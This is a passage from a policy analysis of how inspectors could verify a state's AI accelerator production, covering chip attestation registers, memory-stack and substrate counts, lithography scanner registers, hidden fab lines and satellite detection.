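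Caliptra's developers have already begun moving to signatures designed to resist quantum computers. A roadmap from the CHIPS Alliance (2025) starts with LMS, a signature scheme that relies only on the strength of a hash function, and then adds ML-DSA-87, one of the NIST standards. Caliptra's factory procedure now covers two certificates for each chip, one with a 96-byte elliptic-curve signature and one with a 4,627-byte ML-DSA-87 signature. The extra size hardly matters, because two ML-DSA signatures for each of 1.5 million chips would take up only about 14 gigabytes.

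For the keys that both sides depend on, the chip should require two signatures from different mathematical families, such as ML-DSA and LMS. A forger would then have to break both, whereas a chip that accepted either one would be only as secure as the weaker. China may not want to rely on American standards, and this rule would let each side choose one of the schemes. Each LMS key can sign only a fixed number of messages, and reusing part of it can make forgery possible, so the HSMs would have to keep an exact count of signatures, which inspectors would want anyway.

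The permanent start-up code in accelerators already in use may be able to check only older types of signature. If those types turned out to be weak, new firmware would not fix the problem, and inspectors would have to go back to checking the chips in person.

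## Could deployed chips and memory supply expose a false production count?

A host state that understates how many AI chips it makes also has to falsify every record that depends on that number. Each accelerator uses compute dies, a substrate and memory, then goes into a server, draws electricity and appears in a buyer's accounts. If China made 1.5 million accelerators and declared 1.4 million, the other 100,000 would have left traces at most of these stages, and inspectors could look for totals that disagree. Comparing two records is most useful when the people who keep one have no control over the other.

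### Matching deployed chips with fab records

Supervised key installation would give inspectors a register of certified chips. At a data centre, they could collect each chip's signed reply to a random number (its attestation) and look up the chip's identity in the register. They would have to follow up any mismatch.

| What inspectors find | Innocent explanation | Possible violation | Next step |
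|---|---|---|---|
| A registered chip that never reports | It is off, broken, in storage or in transit | The host moved it to a hidden site | The host produces the chip or its remains |
| One identity in two places | An error in the register | Someone copied the chip's key | Inspectors compare both chips with the physical features on record |
| An identity that is not in the register | The chip is foreign or older than the agreement | The chip bypassed the key station | Inspectors read the die numbers and trace them to a wafer |
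| A label that does not match the chip's signed identity | A technician replaced a part | Someone relabelled the server to hide a missing one | Inspectors open the server and test the chip |

Registered chips that are silent because they are off, broken or in transit would probably be the most common problem. If 1 per cent of 1.4 million registered chips were silent at any time, that would be 14,000 chips, more than the lower end of Baker's range for a serious violation. The agreement would need a deadline, perhaps 30 days, for the host to produce a silent chip or its remains. Inspectors would also need current inventories. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that US export records show cumulative shipments but not what is at a site now. Only certain approved data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

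A duplicate identity is stronger evidence of cheating, but a careful host could hide it by leaving the original chip in a declared data centre and never letting the copy report. If chips needed regular licence renewals, the copy would have to make contact too, and inspectors would see two renewal requests under one identity. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts a key can also fake the chip's location.

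Printed serial numbers are much easier to fake than signed replies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes the 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The alleged scheme replaced servers already smuggled to China with non-working replicas that carried copied labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Gregory Allen's written testimony to a US House committee quotes an earlier investigation, which found that smugglers also copied serial numbers when they knew an inspection was coming.

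A dummy server cannot sign a fresh random number, but a hidden cable could pass the number to the real chip elsewhere. To prevent this, inspectors could disconnect the server from the network before testing it. They could also ask the owner at short notice to send back a randomly chosen chip, which the laboratory could then compare with the agreed design. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates this method as highly effective, but nobody yet uses it for export controls.

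The main gap is that chips in a hidden data centre never report. Matching identities would expose undeclared chips only if the host used them at a site inspectors visit.

### Estimating production from serial numbers

Inspectors can sometimes estimate total production from a few serial numbers. Allied statisticians did this in the Second World War to estimate how many tanks Germany was making. If a factory numbers its products 1, 2, 3 and so on, the estimate is

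N ≈ m(1 + 1/k) − 1

where N is the total number made, k is the number of items seen and m is the highest serial number among them. The k numbers divide the range up to m into k gaps, with an average of m/k − 1 unseen numbers in each. The formula assumes that one more gap of average size lies above the highest number.

Suppose a host declares 100,000 chips, and inspectors check 50 at random and find that the highest serial number is 117,600. The estimated total is 117,600 × 1.02 − 1, or 119,951. The typical error is about 2 per cent with a sample of 50 chips and 9 per cent with ten. A single chip numbered above 100,000 would disprove the declaration, and the formula also estimates how many chips the host left out.

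The method assumes that serial numbers start at 1 and have no gaps or repeats, and that inspectors are equally likely to see any chip. A cheating host could easily break the last assumption. If it gave its undeclared chips the numbers 100,001 to 120,000 and kept them all in a hidden data centre, the highest number in a sample of 50 would be about 98,000. The estimate would then be near 100,000, which matches the false declaration.

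The estimate would work better if the factory numbered its chips before anyone decided which to hide. The hidden chips' numbers would be scattered through the range, so the visible chips would still include numbers close to 120,000. But a host that expected this could renumber the chips or use random numbers. Under an agreement, inspectors would have the exact count of certificates, so they would hardly need an estimate. The method is more useful to outsiders who can buy or examine some chips before any agreement exists.

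### The limit set by memory

Inspectors can use HBM to count chips without relying on the chips to report anything, because each accelerator model needs a fixed number of HBM stacks. The table uses the specifications in Epoch AI's study of Huawei.

| Accelerator | Memory | HBM stacks per accelerator | Accelerators from a million stacks, with no losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 64 GB | 4 | 250,000 |
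| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 8 | 125,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, smaller version | 96 GB | 4 | 250,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, larger version | 144 GB | 4 | 250,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB, probably not HBM | 0 | No limit |

The largest number of HBM accelerators that a country can finish in a year is

(opening stock + domestic output + imports − closing stock) × packaging yield ÷ stacks per accelerator

where imports include smuggled stacks, and the packaging yield allows for stacks lost when a package fails.

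Epoch AI's figures for the foreign stockpile illustrate the calculation. Chinese firms had about 13 million stacks of 16 GB before US export controls took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. Huawei then made roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which needed 6.1 million stacks. At a packaging yield of 80 per cent, it would have used 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same yield.

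That result is very sensitive to the assumptions. If 90 per cent of the stockpile went to Huawei, the remainder would be enough for 410,000 910Cs. A packaging yield of 90 per cent would also give 410,000. A change of ten percentage points in either assumption therefore adds 130,000 accelerators, which is more than the 100,000-chip violation in the example.

Outsiders did notice the stockpiling. In its study of chip components, Epoch AI estimated the size of the world HBM market from the revenue of suppliers such as SK Hynix and Micron, then subtracted what four large American chip designers had used. In the last quarter of 2024, $2.65 billion of HBM was left over, or 36 per cent of the market. The share fell to 15 per cent in the next quarter, after the controls began. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone exported about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024. Supplier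 revenue is a good independent check because the foreign suppliers had no reason to hide Huawei's purchases in their accounts. But the leftover amount also includes other buyers' purchases and errors in the model, so it cannot be used to calculate an exact number of stacks.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates it by assuming that unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors came from smuggled HBM, then converting the excess to memory at $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. HBM stacks are also easy to hide because each measures only about 11 by 11 millimetres. The 40,000 stacks needed for 10,000 950DTs would cover less than five square metres.

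### How the memory limit loosens

The memory limit is weakest for the 950PR, which accounts for half of Epoch AI's forecast for Ascend production in 2026. Its memory seems to resemble LPDDR, the type used in phones, which Chinese factories make in far larger quantities than HBM. Ma reports that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, announced two new LPDDR chips in September 2026 along with mass production on a new manufacturing platform. The supply of phone memory is so large and has so many other uses that inspectors could not use it to set a tight upper limit on how many AI chips were made.

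Huawei brands the memory in the 950DT as HiZQ 2.0, but Epoch AI expects it to come from CXMT, from a smaller Chinese company called XMC, and from smugglers. An inspector who counted HiZQ 2.0 as a separate source would count the same stacks twice.

China's HBM output is also growing quickly. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI's forecast of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026 treats the 30,000 as the rate at the end of the year and accounts for the five-month production lag. Without those two timing assumptions, the same wafer figures would support about 960,000 accelerators.

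CXMT could also make more HBM without building anything new. The SemiAnalysis figures imply that HBM will take 8.6 per cent of CXMT's memory wafers in 2026. If CXMT secretly moved another percentage point of its wafers to HBM, its HBM output would rise by nearly 12 per cent. The total number of wafers would stay the same, so inspectors would have to count the HBM stacks at the plants that assemble them to notice the change.

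A limit calculated from memory supply can expose a false count only when the factory is using nearly all the memory it can get, so it will be of little use once memory is plentiful. If a country has enough HBM for 3 million accelerators and declares 1.4 million, the limit can't show whether it actually made 1.4 million or 1.5 million.

Counting stacks at the packaging plant would avoid this problem. Suppose a plant that makes only 950DTs receives a million stacks in a year. Inspectors see 60,000 destroyed in failed packages and find 40,000 left in storage. The other 900,000 must be in accelerators, which should number 225,000 at four stacks each. If the plant declares 200,000, it has to explain 100,000 missing stacks. Inspectors should count stacks rather than gigabytes, because the two versions of the 950DT have the same number of stacks but differ in capacity by half.

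The number of memory stacks needed also depends on the mix of models, because a 910C takes twice as many as a 910B. For 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, while the research firm Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each, according to Epoch AI's account of its sales data. Bernstein's total is 13 per cent lower, but its chips would need 28 per cent fewer stacks. An inspector who knew how many stacks Huawei had used could tell which estimate was closer.

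### Packaging, servers and electricity

Counting substrates could reveal chips that the memory count misses. Every packaged accelerator needs a substrate, whatever memory it has, and a substrate designed for one model rarely fits another. Inspectors could compare the number of substrates delivered to a packaging plant with the total of chips shipped, failed packages and unused substrates. The host could buy substrates secretly, so inspectors would need the supplier's delivery records as well as the plant's.

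Packaging capacity is a much weaker check. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used 98 to 99 per cent of TSMC's main advanced packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, then 83 to 86 per cent for the rest of 2025. A plant that uses 85 per cent of its capacity could package almost 18 per cent more chips. Epoch AI's data cover only TSMC, and the plants that package Ascend chips do not publish comparable figures.

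Sales revenue can give a rough count of chips sold, but only if the price is known. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. That would be 600,000 chips at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT, or 1.5 million at $8,000 each. Because the revenue figure is consistent with both counts, it cannot confirm a production forecast.

Published unit numbers are better. Cambricon, a listed Chinese designer whose chips SMIC makes, reported that it produced 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436. Epoch AI estimates that about 110,000 of those sold were the company's main AI accelerator and the rest were small, cheap chips. Even with these numbers, inspectors would have to find the roughly 10,000 unsold units in a warehouse. Sales can also exceed production. The same report implies that Cambricon sold about 39,000 units in 2024, when it made only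 about 25,000.

A buyer's records can help confirm a seller's. Cambricon earned 79 per cent of its 2024 revenue from its largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance. Other reports said ByteDance bought about 20,000 of Cambricon's main accelerators, or 80 per cent of the estimated total. The two percentages come from different kinds of evidence, so the match is encouraging.

Customs records provide a similar check when chips or servers cross a border, because two governments record the same trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference suggested smuggling. But an Ascend chip that SMIC makes and a Chinese company installs never crosses a border, so no foreign customs office records it.

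Large clusters also need a lot of other equipment. Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks. To run 100,000 undeclared chips this way, a secret project would need about 260 systems, with more than 4,000 racks and the optical links between them. Makers of servers and network equipment would have sales records for these parts. A project with 10,000 chips would need only about 26 systems, which would be much easier to hide among ordinary orders.

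Electricity use is a weak way to count chips but can help to find a large site. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s steadily draws about 10 megawatts. Smelters, fabs, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily, so a large, steady load is not enough to identify an AI data centre. At this size, the cooling towers are usually visible from space. An automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its satellite image sample and missed all the smaller ones. A site a hundredth as large could fit in a 12-metre container, and its cooling equipment would look like that on many ordinary buildings.

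Power capacity gives a better estimate of chip numbers when a company also reveals which chips it has. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed both its number of chips and its power capacity for 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI used those figures to calculate that each added H100 or H200 accounted for 1,472 watts, including its share of the other server equipment. For the newer B300, Epoch AI estimates 2,258 watts. An inspector who knew only that a site had a 100-megawatt computing load therefore couldn't tell whether it held about 68,000 of the older chips or 44,000 of the newer ones.

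### How much outsiders have been able to count

Epoch AI has made the most ambitious public attempt to count the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that its data covered 20.2 million chips, of which it could trace 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. It had traced only 15 per cent of the total to specific data centres, although its search for data centres covered only large sites. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

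This is impressive for researchers working from public information, but it relies on conditions that do not hold in China. At the end of 2025, five American technology companies owned 71 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI had counted, and they and their suppliers publish detailed accounts. Epoch AI assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group rather than to individual companies. Outside accounting is therefore weakest in China, where American inspectors would most want it.

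Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. This gave Epoch AI a rare chance to test its model, which estimates shipments from revenue and prices. The model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8 per cent too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15 per cent too low. The total was only 2 per cent too low because the errors largely cancelled out. Inspectors could easily put too much trust in a total if they didn't know that it hid larger errors.

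Sales figures also leave out unsold chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* excludes them from its main figures, and Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. A simple mistake can distort the total as much as missing data. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in how it subtracted Oracle's chips. The error had inflated the world total by the equivalent of about a million H100s, or 5 per cent.

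Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Inspectors who found unexplained computing power there would have to rule out Nvidia chips before accusing SMIC of hiding production.

The table applies the errors from these cases to an output of 1.5 million chips. The errors for China would probably be larger, since most of the cases involve American companies, which publish more than Huawei does.

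| Check | Error or disagreement in a known case | Equivalent for 1.5 million chips | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates matched with signed replies | Close to none for chips that report | Close to none | Chips in hidden data centres |
| Serial numbers from 50 random chips | About 2% | 30,000 | Chips numbered separately and kept out of sight |
| Foreign HBM stockpile | 46% if one assumption changes by ten points | Not comparable, because many chips use other memory | Chips without HBM, and smuggled stacks |
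| Packaging estimates | 3% to 27% between Epoch AI and JP Morgan | 45,000 to 405,000 | Plants that nobody has listed |
| Revenue divided by price | 8% to 15% for Nvidia's two generations | 120,000 to 225,000 | Unsold chips, and chips a government takes without a sale |
| Power capacity | About 6% for CoreWeave's computing power | 90,000 | Small sites, and sites with a false purpose |

A hidden 100,000 chips would be 6.7 per cent of the total. Among outside estimates, only the best packaging and power figures would be precise enough to reveal them, and both come from companies that had no reason to deceive. Inspectors with access to the plants could do much better by counting memory stacks and substrates directly.

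### When several checks fail together

Agreement between several checks adds confidence only if the checks could have disagreed. Suppose each of three checks has a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation. If they are independent, all three will miss the violation 12.5 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the same falsified ledger, and so succeed or fail together, all three will miss it 50 per cent of the time, and inspectors will wrongly think they have confirmed the count three times.

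Some of the outside estimates share a source. Epoch AI uses its own estimates of chip sales to calculate how much memory and packaging each American designer used. If a sales estimate is 10 per cent too low, the memory and packaging figures will also be about 10 per cent too low, and all three will still agree. The memory suppliers' revenue is a separate source, so a comparison with the total supply of HBM is a more useful test.

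A hidden data centre would defeat signed replies, serial numbers and server inspections, because all three need access to the chips. The memory and substrate counts would still work if the undeclared chips had passed through a declared packaging plant, but not if the host had a secret packaging plant with its own supplies.

China's move to domestic suppliers will make the remaining checks less independent. When Huawei used Samsung's memory and TSMC's dies, companies in South Korea and Taiwan had records that Beijing could not alter. If CXMT supplies the memory and SMIC the dies, one government can tell both what to report. An agreement could require memory makers, substrate makers and packaging plants to submit their figures before seeing one another's, but a government could still coordinate the figures in advance. Inspectors would be harder to fool if they counted the memory stacks as they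 left CXMT and again as they arrived at the packaging plant.

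## Could a state hide an AI chip production line?

A state would find it very hard to build an entire fab in secret, but it could probably hide accelerator production in a known plant. Inspectors can count dies and memory stacks only at plants on their list, so they also need a way to find plants, rooms and machines that the state left off it.

### Three places to hide production

The host could build a secret fab, install a hidden line inside a declared fab, or switch a declared fab from ordinary chips to accelerators.

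| | What the host needs | What could reveal it | Main difficulty for inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret fab | A new building, a full set of machines, power, water and trained staff | Construction, missing machines, suppliers' records, informants | They don't know where to look |
| Hidden line in a declared fab | Spare floor space and extra machines | Differences between the building and its plans, missing machines | The plant's ordinary work explains the deliveries, power use and staff |
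| Switched fab | New masks and, for an older process, some new machines | Masks, scanner logs, the dies themselves | The building and most of the machines have a lawful purpose |

Fabs that switch from other chips to AI chips get the least attention in proposals for AI agreements. Inspectors might never check a plant for AI chips if it had declared only phone or car chips.

Switching to AI chips is easiest at a fab that already makes phone processors on a 7 nm-class process, because it only has to load different masks. A 28 nm fab would need a new process, finer etching and a long effort to raise yields, but it may already own suitable scanners. According to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP about sales of chipmaking machines to China, fabs can also use ASML's NXT:1980i, a scanner suited to 28 nm chips, to make 7 nm chips.

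In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to Congress, McGuire (2025) lists new SMIC fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that the company presents as 28 nm plants. McGuire says evidence suggests they are working on much more advanced processes, but doesn't describe the evidence. An inspector could treat this claim as a good reason to visit, but not as proof.

### The bridge between two SMIC buildings

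Two SMIC fabs that share an overhead wafer track show how a badly drawn boundary can hide capacity. According to Patel and colleagues, one building works on advanced chips and is on the US Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it. SMIC says the other runs only older processes, so that building can import many machines that the first cannot.

A wafer from the restricted building could therefore cross this "wafer bridge", go through an imported machine and return. An inspector who visited only the unrestricted building would find every machine at the location listed in its import papers. Patel and colleagues have no direct evidence that the buildings share restricted work, but the bridge makes sharing easy.

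They found similar arrangements elsewhere. Pengjin High-Tech, a start-up not on the Entity List, was building a cleanroom across the street from PengXinWei, which is listed. Another unlisted company had a new fab next to SMIC's in Shenzhen. Companies can also have machines delivered to a warehouse and later move them to any fab.

An inspected site should therefore include every building that wafers can reach without passing an inspector, along with nearby warehouses that hold chipmaking machines. Patel and colleagues go further and recommend that export officials treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable and repeat their checks after installation. A practical version for an AI agreement would make every building with an immersion scanner a declared site, whatever its operator claims to produce. This would cover many fabs that have nothing to do with AI, including memory plants, but most of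 them would need only a check on their scanners and masks.

### Keeping track of the scanners

An immersion scanner prints finer patterns by holding a thin layer of water between its lens and the wafer. According to testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), every Huawei chip and every stack of high-bandwidth memory depends on ASML's immersion machines, and Chinese buyers either stockpile imported machines or divert them to more advanced lines. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that ASML accounts for 90 per cent of shipments of these scanners. Nikon, in Japan, also makes them, so two foreign companies have sales records that Beijing cannot alter.

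Those records show a rapid build-up. McGuire says China bought 15 to 20 ASML immersion scanners a year in 2021 and 2022, then 90 in 2024. The congressional report puts China's share of ASML's immersion sales at 26 per cent in 2022, 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024. ASML shipped 129 of the machines worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Seventy per cent of 129 is about 90, which matches McGuire's figure for 2024.

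The total number in China is less certain. The American Enterprise Institute gives a figure of "several hundred" machines, but applies it to all deep ultraviolet scanners in one place and only to immersion scanners in another. TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) gives a larger figure that also includes measuring equipment. McGuire's figures add up to 120 to 130 immersion scanners for 2021, 2022 and 2024 alone.

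An agreement could turn the sales records into a register of scanners. ASML and Nikon would give inspectors the serial number and delivery address of every scanner, and the host would have to show inspectors each machine or its remains. The register would need regular updates because more machines may be delivered. *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (House Select Committee on China, April 2026) cited reports that ASML planned to begin shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of the year.

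Service records would help inspectors track the scanners after delivery. The scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does this work at the fab, according to the American Enterprise Institute. McGuire adds that companies from US-allied countries keep staff at advanced Chinese fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei. If a scanner missed two services, inspectors would have good reason to ask where it was. Orders for spare parts would roughly indicate how much a scanner is used, because its light source wears out as it fires.

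Usage logs would be more precise. Patel and colleagues say all advanced chipmaking machines send some operating data to their manufacturers. They add that Chinese national security law stops American companies from sharing this data with foreign parties, so the agreement would need an exemption. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants US officials to require location trackers in suitable machines, and routine visits by toolmakers to check that fabs use the machines only for permitted processes. The committee proposed both measures for export controls, but they would also suit an AI agreement.

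The host could weaken the register by maintaining machines without ASML's help. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* reports that Chinese fabs have used outside engineers and grey-market parts to rebuild older ASML machines. A fab might dismantle three registered scanners, declare all three scrapped, and build one working scanner from the parts. Inspectors should therefore register each scanner's lens and wafer stage separately, and watch both being destroyed when a fab retires the machine.

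American policy could also make the register less useful. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban the sale of immersion scanners to leading Chinese chipmakers and the servicing of machines they already have. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its scanners running without ASML's help. But the ban would also end the service visits through which outsiders learn where the scanners are. A government that wanted an inspection agreement later would benefit from collecting a full list of machines and locations before it stopped the visits.

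### How many scanners would a hidden line need?

If a hidden line starts 5,000 wafers a month and each wafer needs 40 passes through an immersion scanner, the line needs 200,000 passes a month. If one scanner can make 120,000 passes a month, the line needs about two scanners.

According to the American Enterprise Institute, the lithography machine China mostly buys can print 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At the lower rate, the theoretical maximum for one machine is 2.4 million passes a year, or 200,000 a month. The assumed 120,000 passes a month is 60 per cent of that, which leaves time for maintenance and delays.

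It also says that a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that a fab without EUV machines must double or quadruple the steps for the dozen or so most critical layers. If 12 layers needed four exposures each and the other 68 needed one, the total would be 116. The number of immersion passes is probably lower, because simpler scanners can print the coarser layers.

| Immersion exposures per wafer | Passes a month for 5,000 wafers | Scanners at 120,000 passes a month | Scanners at the theoretical ceiling |
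|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200,000 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 80 | 400,000 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 116 | 580,000 | 4.8 | 2.9 |

The line would therefore need between one and five scanners. Even five would be one in 18 of the scanners Chinese companies bought in 2024.

Knowing China's total scanner capacity would not help inspectors find a hidden line. At 116 exposures per wafer, the 60,000 advanced wafers a month that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026 would need 58 scanners. The scanners China bought in 2024 alone would cover that and leave 32 machines, enough for another 33,000 wafers a month. Most of China's scanners are presumably used to make ordinary chips and memory, but a host could cite that work to explain almost any number of machines.

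The register would have to be exact, because one missing scanner could be enough for a serious violation. At a 30 per cent yield, 10,000 accelerators would require 830 wafers. Each wafer needs 116 exposures, or about 96,000 in total, which one scanner could complete in less than a month. The same scanner could print the wafers for 100,000 accelerators, the upper end of Baker's range, in about eight months.

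A host could also secretly use declared scanners. Spread over a year, 96,000 passes would be about 0.1 per cent of the work of 58 scanners, far too little to notice in the total number of passes. To detect them, inspectors would need the record of which mask and which wafers went into each machine.

A switched 28 nm fab could hide more. In a hypothetical example, such a fab makes 40,000 wafers a month with 15 immersion exposures each. A tenth of its scanner time could expose about 500 wafers of 7 nm-class accelerators, yielding some 6,000 accelerators a month. The fab's ordinary output would fall by a tenth, which its managers could explain as a slow month.

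Besides scanners, the host would need machines for etching, depositing thin films, implanting ions, cleaning and measuring. McGuire says five American, Dutch and Japanese companies have 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for chipmaking equipment, and all of the market for measurement and inspection machines. A register of those machines would therefore provide a second check, based on different companies' records. But the American records may be out of date, because US rules made American companies stop servicing equipment at advanced Chinese fabs.

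### Scanners made in China

Foreign sales records will become less useful as Chinese companies learn to make their own chipmaking machines. McGuire estimated in November 2025 that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make 90 nm chips, which first went on sale in 2004. Chinese toolmakers had just 14 per cent of their home market in 2023.

Chinese manufacturers have since made progress with immersion scanners, though outsiders know little about it. The congressional report linked a prototype under test at SMIC to a company called Yuliangsheng. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* later named a different company. TrendForce's *Geopolitics & Lithography* (2026) describes the Chinese manufacturers as advancing but not a near-term threat to ASML.

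A scanner that is too slow for a commercial fab can still be good enough for a secret line. Bits&Chips' *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets* argues that a Chinese immersion scanner probably prints only a handful of wafers an hour, while a commercial fab needs about a hundred and ASML's best machines exceed three hundred.

Five scanners, each printing five wafers an hour without a break, would make 219,000 exposures a year. At 116 exposures per finished wafer, that is about 1,900 wafers, or nearly 23,000 accelerators at a 30 per cent yield. These assumptions are very optimistic for the host, since early machines break down often and align patterns poorly. If the scanners ran half the time and only 10 per cent of the dies worked, the total would fall below 4,000. The lower end of Baker's range, 10,000 accelerators, falls between these two totals, so inspectors could not ignore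 even slow machines.

Records of Chinese scanners would also be less independent, because one owner could control both the seller's and the buyer's records. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Yuliangsheng belongs to the toolmaker SiCarrier, and SiCarrier's owner, an agency of the Shenzhen city government, also owns three chipmakers.

Inspectors could instead watch the gates of the scanner factories. Scanners are large, rare and slow to build, so they resemble missiles much more than chips do. Baker suggests portal monitoring and perhaps cameras at highly centralised suppliers further up the supply chain. A team at the gate could record each scanner as it left, and inspectors at the fabs could confirm its arrival. Inspectors would first have to know about every factory that assembled scanners.

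EUV machines would reduce the number of exposures. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices* cites an ASML figure of nine lithography steps for 7 nm chips made with EUV alone, apparently counting only the finest layers. If China developed a reliable EUV machine, a hidden line would need less scanner time for each wafer, and ASML would have no record of the machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips, which is a long way from a reliable machine.

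### Wafers, photoresist and other supplies

Materials are a weaker check than machines because ordinary fabs use the same materials. The table shows roughly what a hidden line processing 5,000 wafers a month would need. It assumes 116 immersion exposures per wafer, each requiring two millilitres of photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that coats the wafer.

| Material | Need | What inspectors could learn |
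|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers | 5,000 a month, or 200 boxes | Whether deliveries to all fabs exceed their declared wafer starts |
| Immersion photoresist | About 1,200 litres a month | Whether a fab uses too much for the chips it claims to make |
| Mask blanks, the plates before patterning | At least 80 for one chip design | Very little, because mask shops reject some plates anyway |
| Process gases | Varies with the process | Whether a site makes chips, but seldom which chips |

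The 5,000 blank wafers would weigh about 640 kilograms. SMIC's reported capacity of 1.117 million 8-inch equivalents a month equals nearly 500,000 12-inch wafers, so the hidden line would use 1 per cent of that number. A host could easily attribute that share to breakages or test wafers unless inspectors had counted those too.

Immersion photoresist might be more useful for catching a fab that switches some of its capacity to secret wafers. In the 28 nm example, the secret wafers take scanner time from lawful ones, so the fab's total photoresist use doesn't change. But the number of wafers falls, so photoresist use per wafer rises by nearly 10 per cent. Inspectors would notice the rise only if they had reliable figures for photoresist use and wafer numbers, and the mix of ordinary products stayed the same.

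Foreign suppliers' records of chipmaking materials would help, as they do with scanners. Grunewald and Phenicie note that Japan restricts exports of some of these materials, which gives Japanese officials records of certain shipments. But one of SiCarrier's subsidiaries began making photoresists and other chemicals in China in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. A state could also stockpile blank wafers before an agreement took effect, since the 830 needed for 10,000 accelerators would fill only 34 boxes. Photoresist is harder to stockpile because it spoils, often within a year.

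### What satellites can distinguish

A new fab is hard to hide while builders are working on it. Satellite images can show the foundations, the size of the building, its cooling equipment and any new power lines. Infrared images can show heat, and Baker mentions a roof where snow doesn't settle as a simpler sign for suspected nuclear plants. Patel and colleagues used satellite photographs to find the fabs next to Entity List plants, and say the search took very little time.

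Those photographs showed where the buildings were, but not what was made inside them. From above, a 28 nm fab can look the same as a 7 nm fab, and a line for phone processors looks the same as one for accelerators. Factories for display panels and some medicines also have large cleanrooms and use a lot of power and water. Satellite images are therefore good evidence of new construction, but they provide almost no evidence that an existing fab has switched to making AI chips.

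A line making 5,000 wafers a month would draw about 10 megawatts and use 1,300 cubic metres of water a day if each wafer took 1,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity and eight cubic metres of water, both illustrative figures. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at around 10 megawatts for data centres, but that limit may not apply to fabs, which have different buildings and equipment. If the line were inside an existing plant, the extra 10 megawatts might be a small part of the plant's total power use.

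Satellite images can also help disprove a false explanation. Iran told nuclear inspectors that nothing had happened at a suspected site during a certain period, but commercial satellite images showed activity there. An AI chip inspector could likewise ask a host to explain a new building, then compare the answer with satellite images taken over several months.

Staff are harder to conceal than electricity use. A secret fab would need engineers with experience of advanced production, and few Chinese companies employ such people. Colleagues would notice if dozens left at once. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants to pay insiders, including people in China, who report serious export violations. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, although informants in the host state would take a great personal risk. But a hidden line in an existing fab could use that fab's own staff, so fewer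 outsiders would have reason to suspect anything.

### Can a covert fab make frontier chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a fab able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. Even if smaller secret fabs became possible, they think these would be easier to find than the data centres that used the chips. *The Closing Window* also considers it unlikely that anyone will soon make AI chips without huge factories, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

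The argument is convincing for a secret fab built from nothing. SMIC makes its best chips in large, well-known plants, with imported machines and foreign technicians, and still has trouble with yield. A secret fab would have to do at least as well with far less outside help.

The argument is much weaker for a production line hidden inside an existing fab, or a fab switched to making AI chips. The state then has no large new building to conceal, and it already has the cleanroom, the staff and a reason to buy supplies. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any fab that inspectors cannot track. But inspectors would have to cover fabs whose operators claim to make only ordinary chips.

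Their evidence also comes mainly from the supply chain around TSMC. Chinese accelerators depend less on that supply chain, because SMIC makes chips without EUV machines and CXMT makes memory.

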